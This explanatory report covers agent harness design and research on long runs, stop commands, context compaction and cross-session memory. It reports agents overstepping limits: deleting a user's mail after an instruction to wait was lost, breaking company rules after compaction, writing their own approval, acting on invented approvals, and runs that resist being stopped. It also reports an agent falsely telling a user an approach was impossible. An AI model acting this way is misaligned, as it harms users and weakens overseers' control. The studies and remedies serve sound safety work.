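After the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped splitting the work into stages and ran the evaluator only at the end. In a four-hour run that cost $124, the evaluator found that the record button in a music program did not record. On easier jobs, Opus 4.6 could manage without the evaluator, which only added cost.

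Claude Code users can now request a simpler version of this check with the /goal command. According to a description quoted in Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering*, the user sets a condition, such as a minimum test score. Whenever Claude tries to stop, a second model checks whether the condition is met and, if it isn't, makes Claude continue. A limit on the number of attempts prevents an endless loop.

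### Runs that last for hours or a simulated year

Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can keep a small business going for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, finds suppliers on the internet, orders stock by email and deals with complaints. Its score is its bank balance at the end. Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, discussed the first version on the podcast Latent Space. The discussion covered "meltdown loops" in long histories and a run in which Claude reported the machine's fees as cybercrime.

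A run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average balance of $15,515. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35, much less than it started with, whereas Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 over six runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate of about $63,000 for a strong human strategy, so there is still room for improvement.

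The final balance measures business skill as well as endurance. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model treated its situation as a possible test, and supplier failures and customer complaints as tricks. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its low score is therefore not evidence that it stalled.

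ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tests longer runs in real time. Its 134 tasks include research problems, large programming jobs and mathematical proofs. Human experts took an average of 57 hours on each. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made three 12-hour attempts each at every task, for a total of about 2,000 runs. Some runs were extended to 28 or 72 hours.

Average scores kept rising, but more and more slowly. They followed the curve *S*(*t*) = *S*max/(1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β), where *t* is the time spent, *S*max is the maximum score the curve approaches, *t*mid is the time it takes to reach half that maximum, and β sets how sharply the score rises. If β = 1 and an agent reaches half its maximum after four hours, it reaches three-quarters after 12.

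These results show that agents can make useful progress for many hours when they receive regular feedback. They don't show how often runs break, because the curve uses the best score so far. If an agent ruined its program in the fourth hour, the curve would not drop. Outside faults also affected the experiment, as GPT-5.4's service became less available in the second half.

Continuous runs did better than several independent attempts that together took the same total time. An agent that restarts without its history therefore loses what it has learned about the task as well as its unfinished work.

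### Waiting for approval

An agent that asks permission before a sensitive action may wait a long time for an answer. If it asks at 6 pm and the user sees the message at 8 am, an overnight job loses 14 hours. A login may expire in the meantime, and if the harness keeps the request only in memory, a crash may erase it.

A harness can reduce the time an agent spends waiting for permission by saving the request, notifying the user and letting the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also ask at the start for permissions the agent will probably need. If nobody replies, the safe default is to leave the action undone and report it as unfinished, because the user might have refused it.

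### How stop commands work

When a user types "stop" into a chat, the agent may be in the middle of a model response or a tool call. The harness may queue the message until the agent's turn ends, which could be dozens of tool calls later, or add it to the prompt before the next model call. In the second case, "stop" is more text at the end of a long history, and the run continues if the model responds with another tool call. It's unclear from Summer Yue's posts which of these happened to her commands to OpenClaw.

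A stop enforced by the harness doesn't depend on the model's response. The harness cancels the current model request, blocks further tool calls and ends any commands still running.

Even an enforced stop can fail to halt everything the agent has started. In the Codex timeout case, ending the main process left another running, and a process that was deleting files could keep running in the same way. The harness also can't recall a payment request that has already reached the bank. If the agent has started other agents, the harness has to stop them too. In one Codex report, a sub-agent treated the history it had inherited as its own instructions and tried to start more sub-agents.

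Features that help a run survive faults can also make it harder to stop. In Anthropic's hosting service, the harness reports a dead container to the model as a tool error, and the model can request a new one. Shutting down the container alone would not end the run. A harness that resumes from a log could restart work the user had stopped, unless the log includes the stop command and the harness checks for it. A completion check such as /goal could send the agent back to work after the user typed "stop" if the harness treated the command as ordinary text.

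## Experiments on shortened context and lost instructions

Summer Yue believed that OpenClaw deleted her mail because compaction had removed her instruction to wait. In 2026, several research teams tested the idea by giving agents a rule, shortening their history and checking whether they still obeyed it.

### How a summary can drop a rule

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that most popular agents compact their history much as Codex does. As the context window fills, the harness sends the whole conversation to a model with a fixed request for a summary, and the agent chooses its next action based on that summary. Claude Code tries measures that take less computation, such as shortening long tool outputs, before it asks for a summary.

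The full history usually stays on disk, but the model no longer sees it. A harness could summarise the full history afresh for each request, but this would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. Agents therefore keep the old summary and later summarise it along with whatever has happened since. The model has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need, and a rule it leaves out stays out unless someone repeats it.

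Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated Yue's situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. They asked it to go through an inbox and suggest what to delete, but added "don't act until I tell you to". In one session, the history passed 100,000 tokens and triggered compaction. The summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and left out the instruction to wait. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, and it deleted ten emails, which was a reasonable next step based on the summary alone.

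Summaries are prone to omitting rules because they are meant to keep the task moving. Anthropic's standard request for a summary covers the state of the work, the next steps and any lessons learned, but not rules. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, point out that a summary can omit a ban or a duty to wait and still look like a complete account of progress. The inbox agent used a different request, written for the coding agent Pi and also used by OpenClaw. This request has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences, but the model still left the rule out.

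### The recreated inbox

The test inbox held 460 messages, most from a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. The agent could list 25 messages at a time with their full text and move any message to the trash without further approval. Wang and colleagues ran the task 20 times up to the first compaction. They then continued each run from its summary five times, with a different wording of "keep going" each time, for a total of 100 sessions.

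No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted mail in 30 of the 100 sessions. When the first message after compaction repeated the rule, they deleted mail in 13.

Agents deleted mail in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary still contained the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it did not (37%). Losing the rule therefore made deletion much more likely, but most agents that had lost it still deleted nothing.

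The effective sample is smaller than 100 sessions, because the sessions share 20 summaries, only five of which kept the rule. The clean record before compaction comes from 20 runs and, by the bound for flawless runs, is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The comparison between 30 and 13 is more informative, because both sets of sessions started from the same summaries and mailboxes.

Repeating the rule didn't fully restore the earlier behaviour. One agent wrote its own approval and deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation while already calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. Some summaries may have dropped the rule and also changed the goal to deleting emails, which would have conflicted with the reminder.

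The experiment makes Yue's explanation more plausible, since it used the same request for a summary as OpenClaw. It didn't test commands to stop. The inbox was about 157,000 tokens, which would fit into the million-token windows of some newer models without compaction, though a large enough inbox would still need it.

### Context rot

An agent can also disobey a rule that is still in its context window. Context rot is the decline in a model's performance as its input grows. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this decline to early mistakes, abandoned search results and other leftover text that keeps influencing the model's output.

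Compaction can remove those leftovers and so reduce context rot. Li and colleagues gave seven open models a short checklist for deciding when to compact. Compared with never compacting, accuracy rose by up to 18 percentage points on competition maths and by five to nine points on web research. Timing mattered, though. When the harness compacted at fixed intervals, one small model corrected 1,486 wrong answers after a summary but also changed 1,009 right answers to wrong ones.

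Wang and colleagues measured both problems in one experiment. They gave gpt-oss-120b a history of about 100,000 tokens from an agent's work that began with a rule, such as to draft emails but never send them. They then made a new request that could lead the model to break the rule, such as asking it to email Sarah. In one version the model chose between two written responses, and in the other it could reply or call a tool. The table shows how often it obeyed the rule.

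| What the model received | Choice of two responses | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 43% | 28% |
| Full history, rule at the start | 66% | 73% |
| Compacted history | 49% | 32% |
| Compacted history, rule added at the end | 97% | 100% |

The model nearly always followed the rule when it came just before the request. In the free version, compliance was 26 points lower when the rule was at the start of a long history, even though it was still in the context. Compaction lowered compliance by another 42 points, almost to the level of a model that had never received the rule. In the version with two responses, length lowered compliance more than compaction did (31 points against 17).

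Switching compaction off would therefore not have solved the problem for this model. Long conversations may weaken prohibitions more than other instructions. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites Gamage's finding that prohibitions weaken as a conversation gets longer.

### How often rules survive

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 invented rules, one at a time, into three kinds of long history. The rules ranged from not opening confidential files to replying only in bullet points. GPT-5.4 judged whether each shortened history still stated the rule, and a person who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with all of them. The table lists most of the methods tested, with the share of rules that survived under each.

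| Method | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's request | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's request | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's request | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's request | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's request | 88% | 98% | 7% |

The eight methods kept 17% of the rules on average, but their results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50% and the open models' summaries about 9%. Two methods that shorten the text without writing a summary kept almost none. The average therefore isn't an estimate of how often a leading product keeps a user's rule.

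The chat histories were also unlike most real work. To reach 100,000 tokens, the researchers joined an average of 128 separate conversations and put the rule at the beginning. The rule was worded to apply for the rest of the session, but few people give an instruction and then start more than a hundred other conversations in the same window.

Another test used 126 real rules from software projects on GitHub, which had been present while agents worked. No method kept more than 29% of them. Even so, gpt-oss-120b chose the response that followed the rule 80–86% of the time after compaction, compared with 93–98% when the rule was added at the end. The finished part of the work may have shown the agent what the rule required.

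Rules survived more often in shorter histories. With the better methods, about 90% survived in the shortest tool-use histories. Summaries came to a few hundred tokens whether they replaced 10,000 tokens or 100,000, so summaries of long histories had to leave out more. Rules that appeared later also survived more often. With Pi's request, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the start of a long tool-use history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. In one comparison, calling a rule important raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%. Repeating a rule also helped, mostly in the first ten repetitions.

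### Company rules and general safety norms

Chen tested how agents behave after compaction. Each agent received a rule, did some routine work and then got a request that would break the rule. For example, one rule forbade emailing anyone outside the company, and the later request was to email an outside lawyer. A program checked the agent's final tool call, so the scoring didn't depend on another model.

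With the full history available, seven models broke no rules in 189 runs. After one compaction of that history, they broke rules in 30% of runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules but only six for general safety norms. Models refused to disclose a customer's social security number even without being told to, because their training covers such cases. Their training gives them no reason to respect a $100 spending limit or write only in English. Violations of the ban on deleting a production database rose by 14 points. A user's instruction to wait for confirmation is more like a company rule, since deleting old newsletters is normally harmless.

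Chen then had three models write summaries for one another, using only the company rules. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule in 15 runs of each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had looked safe in the main test because its own summaries kept the rule, but it broke the rule in more than half its runs when it worked from another model's summary. The choice of agent also mattered, although Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. Given DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did. Averaged over the table, changing the summariser moved the violation rate by up to 51 percentage points, and changing the agent moved it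 by up to 26.

The summaries were unusually short. As Chen raised the word limit from 15 to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Wang and colleagues' summaries were roughly 350–860 tokens long, so Chen's longer limit is closer to ordinary practice. But in another test, repeated compaction raised violations from zero to 78% over four rounds.

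The effect also appeared in software that developers use to build agents. With the summariser from LangMem, a memory toolkit, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%.

### Whether the missing rule is the cause

A summary removes much more than the rule, so an agent might misbehave after compaction for some other reason, such as missing details about the task. Chen tested this with GLM-5.1 by changing only whether the summary included the rule. The agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary.

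Ying and colleagues carried out the largest test of this kind, with 1,800 simulated runs by five models. In one task, an agent had to plan how to undo a failed software release without changing the live system. It was told to wait for the person in charge if a preliminary check failed. The check always failed, and a tool for undoing the release then became available. When the context was shortened to a summary that included the goal, the failed check and the available fix, but not the order to wait, Tencent's hy4-preview changed the live system. When the summary included the order, the same model asked for permission.

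The researchers varied three conditions separately: whether the task was urgent, whether the rule was missing, and whether the agent had a tool that could break it. Agents with such a tool broke the rule in 55% of runs when it was missing and 9% when it was present. Agents without the tool never broke the rule because they had no means to. Urgency had a smaller effect, raising violations from 49% to 61% among agents that had the tool but not the rule.

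In ten new tasks, all urgent and all with the tool available, agents broke rules that were missing from their context in 62% of 250 runs. They broke none in another 250 runs where the rules stayed in context. Ying and colleagues then compared two kinds of compaction on four of these tasks. After compaction, the violation rate was 0% when the summary included the rules and 87% when it left them out.

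The 87% is higher than a typical figure because the four tasks had the most violations in the earlier test. The researchers also removed the rules on purpose, so their results don't show how often an ordinary summary would lose them. That evidence comes from Wang and colleagues and from Chen, in whose experiments models wrote the summaries and dropped rules without being told to.

Together, the three experiments are good evidence that compaction can cause violations by removing a rule. Ordinary summaries sometimes lose rules, agents that have lost a rule break it more often, and restoring it reduces violations even when the task and tools stay the same. In 63 checked runs where the rule had disappeared, Chen's agents broke it 40% of the time, close to the 47% for agents that had never been given one.

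The experiments are weaker evidence about how often this happens in current products. All the tools were simulated, and many requests were designed to tempt the agent into a violation. Chen ruled out length as a cause with a history of only 5,900 tokens, which is too short to provide much evidence about context rot. None of the three teams reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Larger windows delay compaction in such models, and better summaries may keep more rules, but a newer agent could still act on a summary that omits the rule.

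### Lost decisions and false conclusions

Compaction can also change how an agent approaches its task even when no rule is involved. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session in which a simulated user wanted to copy text from a terminal without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that an extension could intercept the program's copy function and decided to build one. Its context was compacted before it had written any of the extension, and afterwards it built a workaround and told the user that the original idea was impossible.

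The researchers reran the session many times from the moment before compaction. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in 15 of 15 runs. It did so in 13 of 35 runs with Pi's default summary and in 24 of 35 with a method Woolford designed. That method keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible text, reduces each tool call to a short label, and lets the agent look up what is missing.

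Pi doesn't show the summarising model the agent's private reasoning, the only place where the agent had stated its decision. In 26 of the 35 summaries, the model stated flatly that an extension could not do the job, although this was false and the question had still been open. Some agents then treated the claim as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no official way to do it.

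A newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had the same difficulty. It kept to the plan in none of 20 runs with Pi's summary, compared with 14 of 20 with a version of Woolford's method that could not retrieve the reasoning.

Woolford and Suzuki chose this session because compaction had already gone wrong in it, so the results don't show how common the problem is. One of the researchers also designed the method that did best, although the models that scored the runs didn't know which method had produced them. In an earlier study by the researchers, the method's advantage in keeping facts and commitments shrank with a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

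False findings can affect permissions as well as plans. If a user has asked an agent to wait, an invented approval is as dangerous as the loss of that instruction. Woolford and Suzuki cite a 2026 study by Wenhui Chu in which agents' summaries of their own work contained approvals that nobody had given, and some agents then took unauthorised actions.

### Keeping rules through compaction

Users can repeat a rule after each compaction, but they have to notice that one has happened. Developers can instead set the harness to request better summaries. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to preserve every continuing rule, the share of rules that survived in the chat histories rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B, though most rules were still lost.

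Compacting earlier, while the history is short, may not preserve rules any better. If a rule has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction of 10,000 tokens, and the chances are independent, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten. That is about the same as the 36% survival rate for gpt-oss-120b after a single compaction of 100,000 tokens.

#### Re-inserting rules unchanged

Chen's remedy, called constraint pinning, stores the rules outside the history and inserts them word for word after every compaction. Each insertion added about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero in all seven models. Pinning still worked when 15 irrelevant rules surrounded the relevant one. Agents also completed 99% of similar but permitted tasks, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, so the reminder didn't make them overcautious.

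Pinning requires a rule that the harness can identify and quote. If a user rejects three suggested deletions in a row because they involve family photographs, the preference is fairly clear, but the user hasn't stated it in a sentence that the harness could pin.

#### Extracting rules separately

Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting rule to a list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list contained 90–95% of the test rules, depending on the kind of history, and agents followed the rules 93–96% of the time.

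Results were weakest for rules about actions, such as not sending messages. The extractor missed 17% of these rules in the chat histories. It reads only what the user writes, so it would also miss a rule in a company document that the agent had opened.

The extractor looks for instructions that would still apply if the user changed the subject, and skips those that belong only to the current task. The test rules made this distinction easier by stating that they applied for the rest of the session, but "Don't act until I tell you to" could fall into either group. The inbox experiment didn't include the extractor, so the extractor's effect on the case that inspired the research is unknown.

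A list can also go out of date. The published procedure adds new rules and skips duplicates, but has no step for removing a rule that the user has lifted. After a user approves a set of deletions, the list might still contain the instruction to wait. The agent would then have to work out which instruction was current, perhaps after another compaction had removed the approval.

#### Protecting parts of the history

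Some harnesses never compact the system message, the general instructions placed at the start of every prompt. When Chen put company rules there, compaction did not increase violations. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rules were in a user's message and by 45 points when rules were in a memory entry. The system message works well for rules that a company knows in advance, but a user who adds a rule halfway through a job usually types it into the chat.

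A harness could protect all user messages instead. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a system that removes old tool results and finished steps in a fixed order, but never removes anything the user wrote. An agent using this system completed 89 tasks in one session of 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with separate sessions. The test did not measure whether the agent obeyed standing instructions.

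Keeping user messages would have preserved the rule in the inbox experiment. But an old message can be far from the agent's next action, and context rot may then weaken its effect. A harness could reduce that risk by also repeating the rule near the end of the prompt, where gpt-oss-120b followed it almost every time.

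## Experiments on memory kept between sessions

A new session starts with only what the harness has saved from earlier ones and can find again.

Suppose a user tells an inbox agent in March, "Delete my bank's payment alerts once they're a week old." The model calls a tool that saves a note, such as "Delete bank payment alerts after 7 days", and the harness writes it to a file or database. In April the user starts a new session and asks the agent to tidy the inbox. The rule can affect what the agent does only after the harness searches the saved notes, finds this one and adds it to the prompt.

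### Ways to store a note

OpenClaw and many coding agents keep their notes in plain text files. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes tools that let a model create, read, update and delete such files. Users can open and correct the files, and the harness can include a short file in every prompt without searching. Once the files grow too long to include, the agent has to search for the right passage and may use the wrong search terms.

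Other harnesses search by similarity of meaning. A model converts each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The harness converts the new request the same way and retrieves the notes with the closest embeddings. This can match "payment alerts" with "messages about card spending", but it doesn't show which of two notes is newer.

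A structured store divides facts into fields or links them in a graph. A graph might connect the bank, the type of message and the dates on which the rule applied. Graphiti, the graph software behind the memory product Zep, marks outdated facts as invalid but keeps them. Building a graph takes far more calls to a model than saving a line of text.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness the Memory*, compared 11 memory designs using three open models and found that none was best overall. A graph-based design did best on questions about long conversations, but could take 10 to 100 times as long as keyword search. Retrieving more notes improved answers to these questions but made agents worse at household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation, apparently because the notes drew the model's attention away from the current situation. On a test of contradictory facts, no design scored above 0.55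 out of 1.

A note can go wrong at every stage, as the bank example shows.

| Fault | Result in the inbox |
|---|---|
| The harness never saves the rule | The alerts pile up |
| The note says "delete messages from the bank" | The agent also deletes statements and loan letters |
| The search misses the note | The agent has to guess what to do with the alerts |
| The search finds a rule the user has since changed | The agent deletes alerts the user now wants |
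| The search finds the old rule and the new one | The model has to choose between them |
| A rewrite shortens the note to "delete bank alerts" | The agent deletes today's alerts too |

Choosing what to save is difficult because a model has to guess what will matter later, as it does in compaction. Mem0 sells memory software that is meant to save nothing from five turns of small talk and exactly one memory from a turn with an important fact.

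Even a correctly saved note may never reach the model. *SAGE* (2026) analyses 39 errors that a graph-based memory system made on questions about facts that had changed. In 36 of them, the right entry was stored, but the search did not rank it among the ten entries passed to the model. In one case, a person's health had changed from "Excellent" to "Poor", but the search returned an older entry and the model answered "Highly Positive".

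### When a user changes a rule

In October the user applies for a mortgage and tells the agent, "Stop deleting the bank's payment alerts. The lender wants to see them." The harness saves this as a second note. In November the user again asks for a tidy inbox, and the harness searches for rules about payment alerts. Both notes match about equally well. If the March note ranks first and the harness passes on only the best match, the agent doesn't receive the October note and deletes the alerts.

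In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) measured how often this kind of mix-up happens, using real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for. The table shows results for 468 facts, each with at least one outdated version.

| Method | Current version ranked first | Old and current versions both in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Search by similarity | 46% | 97% |
| Search by similarity, then put the newer of the top two first | 93% | 97% |
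| Overwrite a note when a new one is similar enough | 86% | 14% |
| Overwrite a note when the new one contains the same full name | 97% | 0% |

Plain similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the facts. These errors would tend to recur, because a search normally returns the same result for the same notes and query. The agent in the example could therefore delete alerts every week until somebody corrected its memory.

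Sorting by date nearly solves the ranking problem but leaves old versions of a statement in the prompt. To test whether these affect accuracy, Murshed compared two methods that always ranked the same statement first and differed only in what came after it. With the dates hidden, the two models answering the questions were 30 and 66 percentage points more accurate when the memory had overwritten the old versions. A harness that stores dates should therefore also show them to the model.

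Overwriting works only if the software matches notes about the same thing. When later statements used a short form of a name, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the exact-name method fell from 97% to 17% and the similarity method from 86% to 51%. Matching short forms by spelling to a list of full names raised the figure to 71%. An inbox user who calls the alerts "those card messages" in October could cause the same problem.

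Overwriting can also destroy a valid rule, for example if the software confuses the bank's alerts with a credit card company's. Graphiti avoids this by keeping outdated facts and marking them as invalid. But Murshed found that Graphiti's default search ignored those marks, so it could still return outdated facts.

### Changes that nobody announces

Sometimes a user says something that makes a saved note obsolete without mentioning the note. The mortgage applicant might say only that the lender needs three months of payment records. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers then asked the AI whether the user still cycled, made a request that assumed the user did, and asked for a commuting plan without mentioning the cycling or the injury.

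The best system answered 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Systems often retrieved the new information but didn't act on it, especially when the user's request assumed that the old situation still held.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland mentions a scorpion in a boot and relentless dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there. But the user could be on holiday, and a careful agent might ask whether they had moved. The broken leg example is a fairer test, because recommending a bicycle would be a mistake whether or not the user plans to cycle again.

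Correcting a fact also doesn't correct what the agent has concluded from it. After the March instruction, the inbox agent might have saved "User doesn't need records of card payments", and that note would remain after the October correction. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested the effect with 462 questions. Accuracy was 90.7% when the memory contained both the corrected fact and an outdated conclusion, and 99.6% without the conclusion. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the added length doesn't explain the drop to 90.7%.

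The harness can find such conclusions if it records which notes each one came from. When the user corrects a note, the harness can then remove or recheck everything based on it. This mattered more the later a correction came, because the agent had drawn more conclusions by then.

### Mistakes stored as experience

Many agents also save records of their own work and use them as examples for similar tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents that answered questions about hospital records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks. Each began with 100 or 180 examples and worked through more than a thousand tasks. The table shows their success rates under four rules for adding new examples.

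| New examples saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving every run was worse than saving nothing, because the agents copied the examples they retrieved. The more a new task resembled an old one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, including its errors. The agent then saved the new output, which could mislead it again later. When the researchers replaced the driving agent's saved outputs with correct ones, its results improved at once.

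Xiong and colleagues also tested a rule that deleted an example after several uses if the runs that relied on it had scored poorly on average. When runs were scored against the correct answers, the rule raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model scored the runs, success on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the model's scoring errors could cause good examples to be deleted.

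The best results therefore depended on an answer key, which a real user doesn't have. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but the same trends appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

A newer study, *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026), attributes problems with memory more to the lessons agents draw from their work than to the records themselves. It tested three open models on household, shopping and science tasks. On average, agents succeeded in 53.5% of new tasks when they saved raw records of their runs, 49.0% when they saved only general lessons, and 49.3% when they saved both.

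The study's own method, which reached 59.9%, keeps the raw records, writes new advice from them when a task seems to need it, and then discards the advice. This stops a mistaken lesson from returning directly in later tasks, though the lesson may still have influenced the record of the run. In a direct comparison on household tasks, discarding the advice instead of saving it raised Llama 4 Scout's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7%, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's only from 92.7% to 96.0%. Saved lessons may therefore do less harm to stronger models, although two models are too few to establish that.

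### Context collapse

Some agents keep all their lessons in one document and have a model rewrite it after every task. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a failure of this method on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. After 60 tasks the document had grown to 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% achieved without any such document.

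The researchers call this context collapse. It damages every later session that uses the document, unlike a bad summary during compaction. The rewrite removed more than 99% of the text, but the full document had added only three percentage points. The model did worse with the shortened version than with no document, so that version may have misled the model as well as leaving things out.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the rewrites with small updates. Their system stores each lesson as a separate numbered item and counts how often it helped or did harm. A model proposes new items, and an ordinary program adds them without changing the rest. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the system scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher on AppWorld than the method whose memory had collapsed. The collapse is a single case, so it doesn't show how often rewriting destroys a memory. But the risk is easy to avoid,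 because a program that only adds items can't accidentally delete the others.

### Early benchmarks and disputed scores

The first widely used memory tests asked questions about old conversations. LoCoMo (2024) has ten long conversations, which *AMA* (2026) puts at about 16,600 tokens each, spread over 27 sessions on average. *LongMemEval* (2024) has 500 questions that test whether a system can extract a fact, combine details from several sessions, reason about time, use updated information and decline to answer when it lacks the information. In the standard version, each question comes with a history of about 115,000 tokens.

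A question such as "Which café does the user like?" specifies what to look for, but an agent asked to order a coffee has to infer that a preference may exist. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) also tests whether a model's replies are consistent with things the user said much earlier. As conversations grew longer, recall of simple facts held up, but the ability to stay consistent with those earlier statements collapsed.

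LoCoMo's answer key also has errors. *We audited LoCoMo*, by penfieldlabs, reports that the key is wrong for 99 of 1,540 questions (6.4%). A language model grades responses to the questions, and one version of this judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong ones.

Vendors have disputed each other's scores on the LoCoMo benchmark since *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) presented Mem0's system and compared it with others. Zep replied in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that its own product scored 75.14%, ten percent better than Mem0. That figure corrected a miscalculation in the first version of the post. Mem0 answered that Zep had set up its software incorrectly. According to Hebb Mind, another competitor, Zep also found that a model given the whole conversation scored about 73%, compared with about 68% for Mem0's best setup.

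By 2026 Zep and Mem0 both advertised scores above 90%. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* reports 94.7% for Zep and 91.6% for Mem0. Mem0's *ai memory benchmarks in 2026* reports 92.5% for Mem0. For Zep it lists 94.7% as "claimed", next to 75.1% from a test by ByteRover, another vendor. The 75.1% nearly matches Zep's corrected score from the original dispute, so it may be an old result. Hebb Mind says it could not reproduce Mem0's 91.6% with Mem0's public code.

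These scores are poor grounds for choosing a product. The published key contains errors, so a system that answers every question correctly scores only 93.6% if the judge follows it. Unless Zep corrected the key, its 94.7% must include answers that matched those errors or that a lenient judge accepted. Vendors also measure different things. Hebb Mind reports that its system found a relevant session for 95.75% of questions but answered only 77.9% correctly.

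### Whether longer context windows make memory unnecessary

A model that can read the entire history may not need software that selects parts of it. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) supports this for histories that fit in the context window. GPT-5-mini with the full text was significantly more accurate than Mem0 on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, though Mem0 remained competitive on a test of users' preferences. With a history of 100,000 tokens, Mem0 became cheaper than using the full text after about ten requests.

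The arguments for storing memory outside the prompt are cost and size. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), which proposes its own storage system, estimates that each question costs $0.57 with 7,000 facts in the prompt and over $8 with 100,000, compared with $0.002 when only the relevant facts are looked up. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) uses records of web agents' work that exceed 100 million tokens, about a hundred times the million-token context windows of some current models.

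*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on linked sessions in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The results suggest that whether search or a memory system improves on keeping the full history depends on the task. On web research, where a single session could exceed 120,000 tokens, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 6% of tasks with the full history and 28% with keyword search. On shopping tasks, which had shorter histories, it almost never succeeded with either, and adding a memory system didn't help.

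Even with a longer context window, the harness has to store the history between sessions. The longer window does avoid some faults, such as failing to save an offhand remark or to find it again. But the model still has to identify which statement is current, and the models in *STALE* that received the whole conversation in order also had trouble with that.

### Tests of acting on memory

In one MemoryArena shopping task, an agent buys a camera in one session and has to find a compatible lens in a later session. No agent completed more than 12% of the shopping tasks, and none completed a group travel plan. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are old by late 2026 standards. Agents that had the full history also failed at the travel plans, so that result probably reflects the difficulty of planning 30 interdependent bookings and activities as much as any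 fault in memory.

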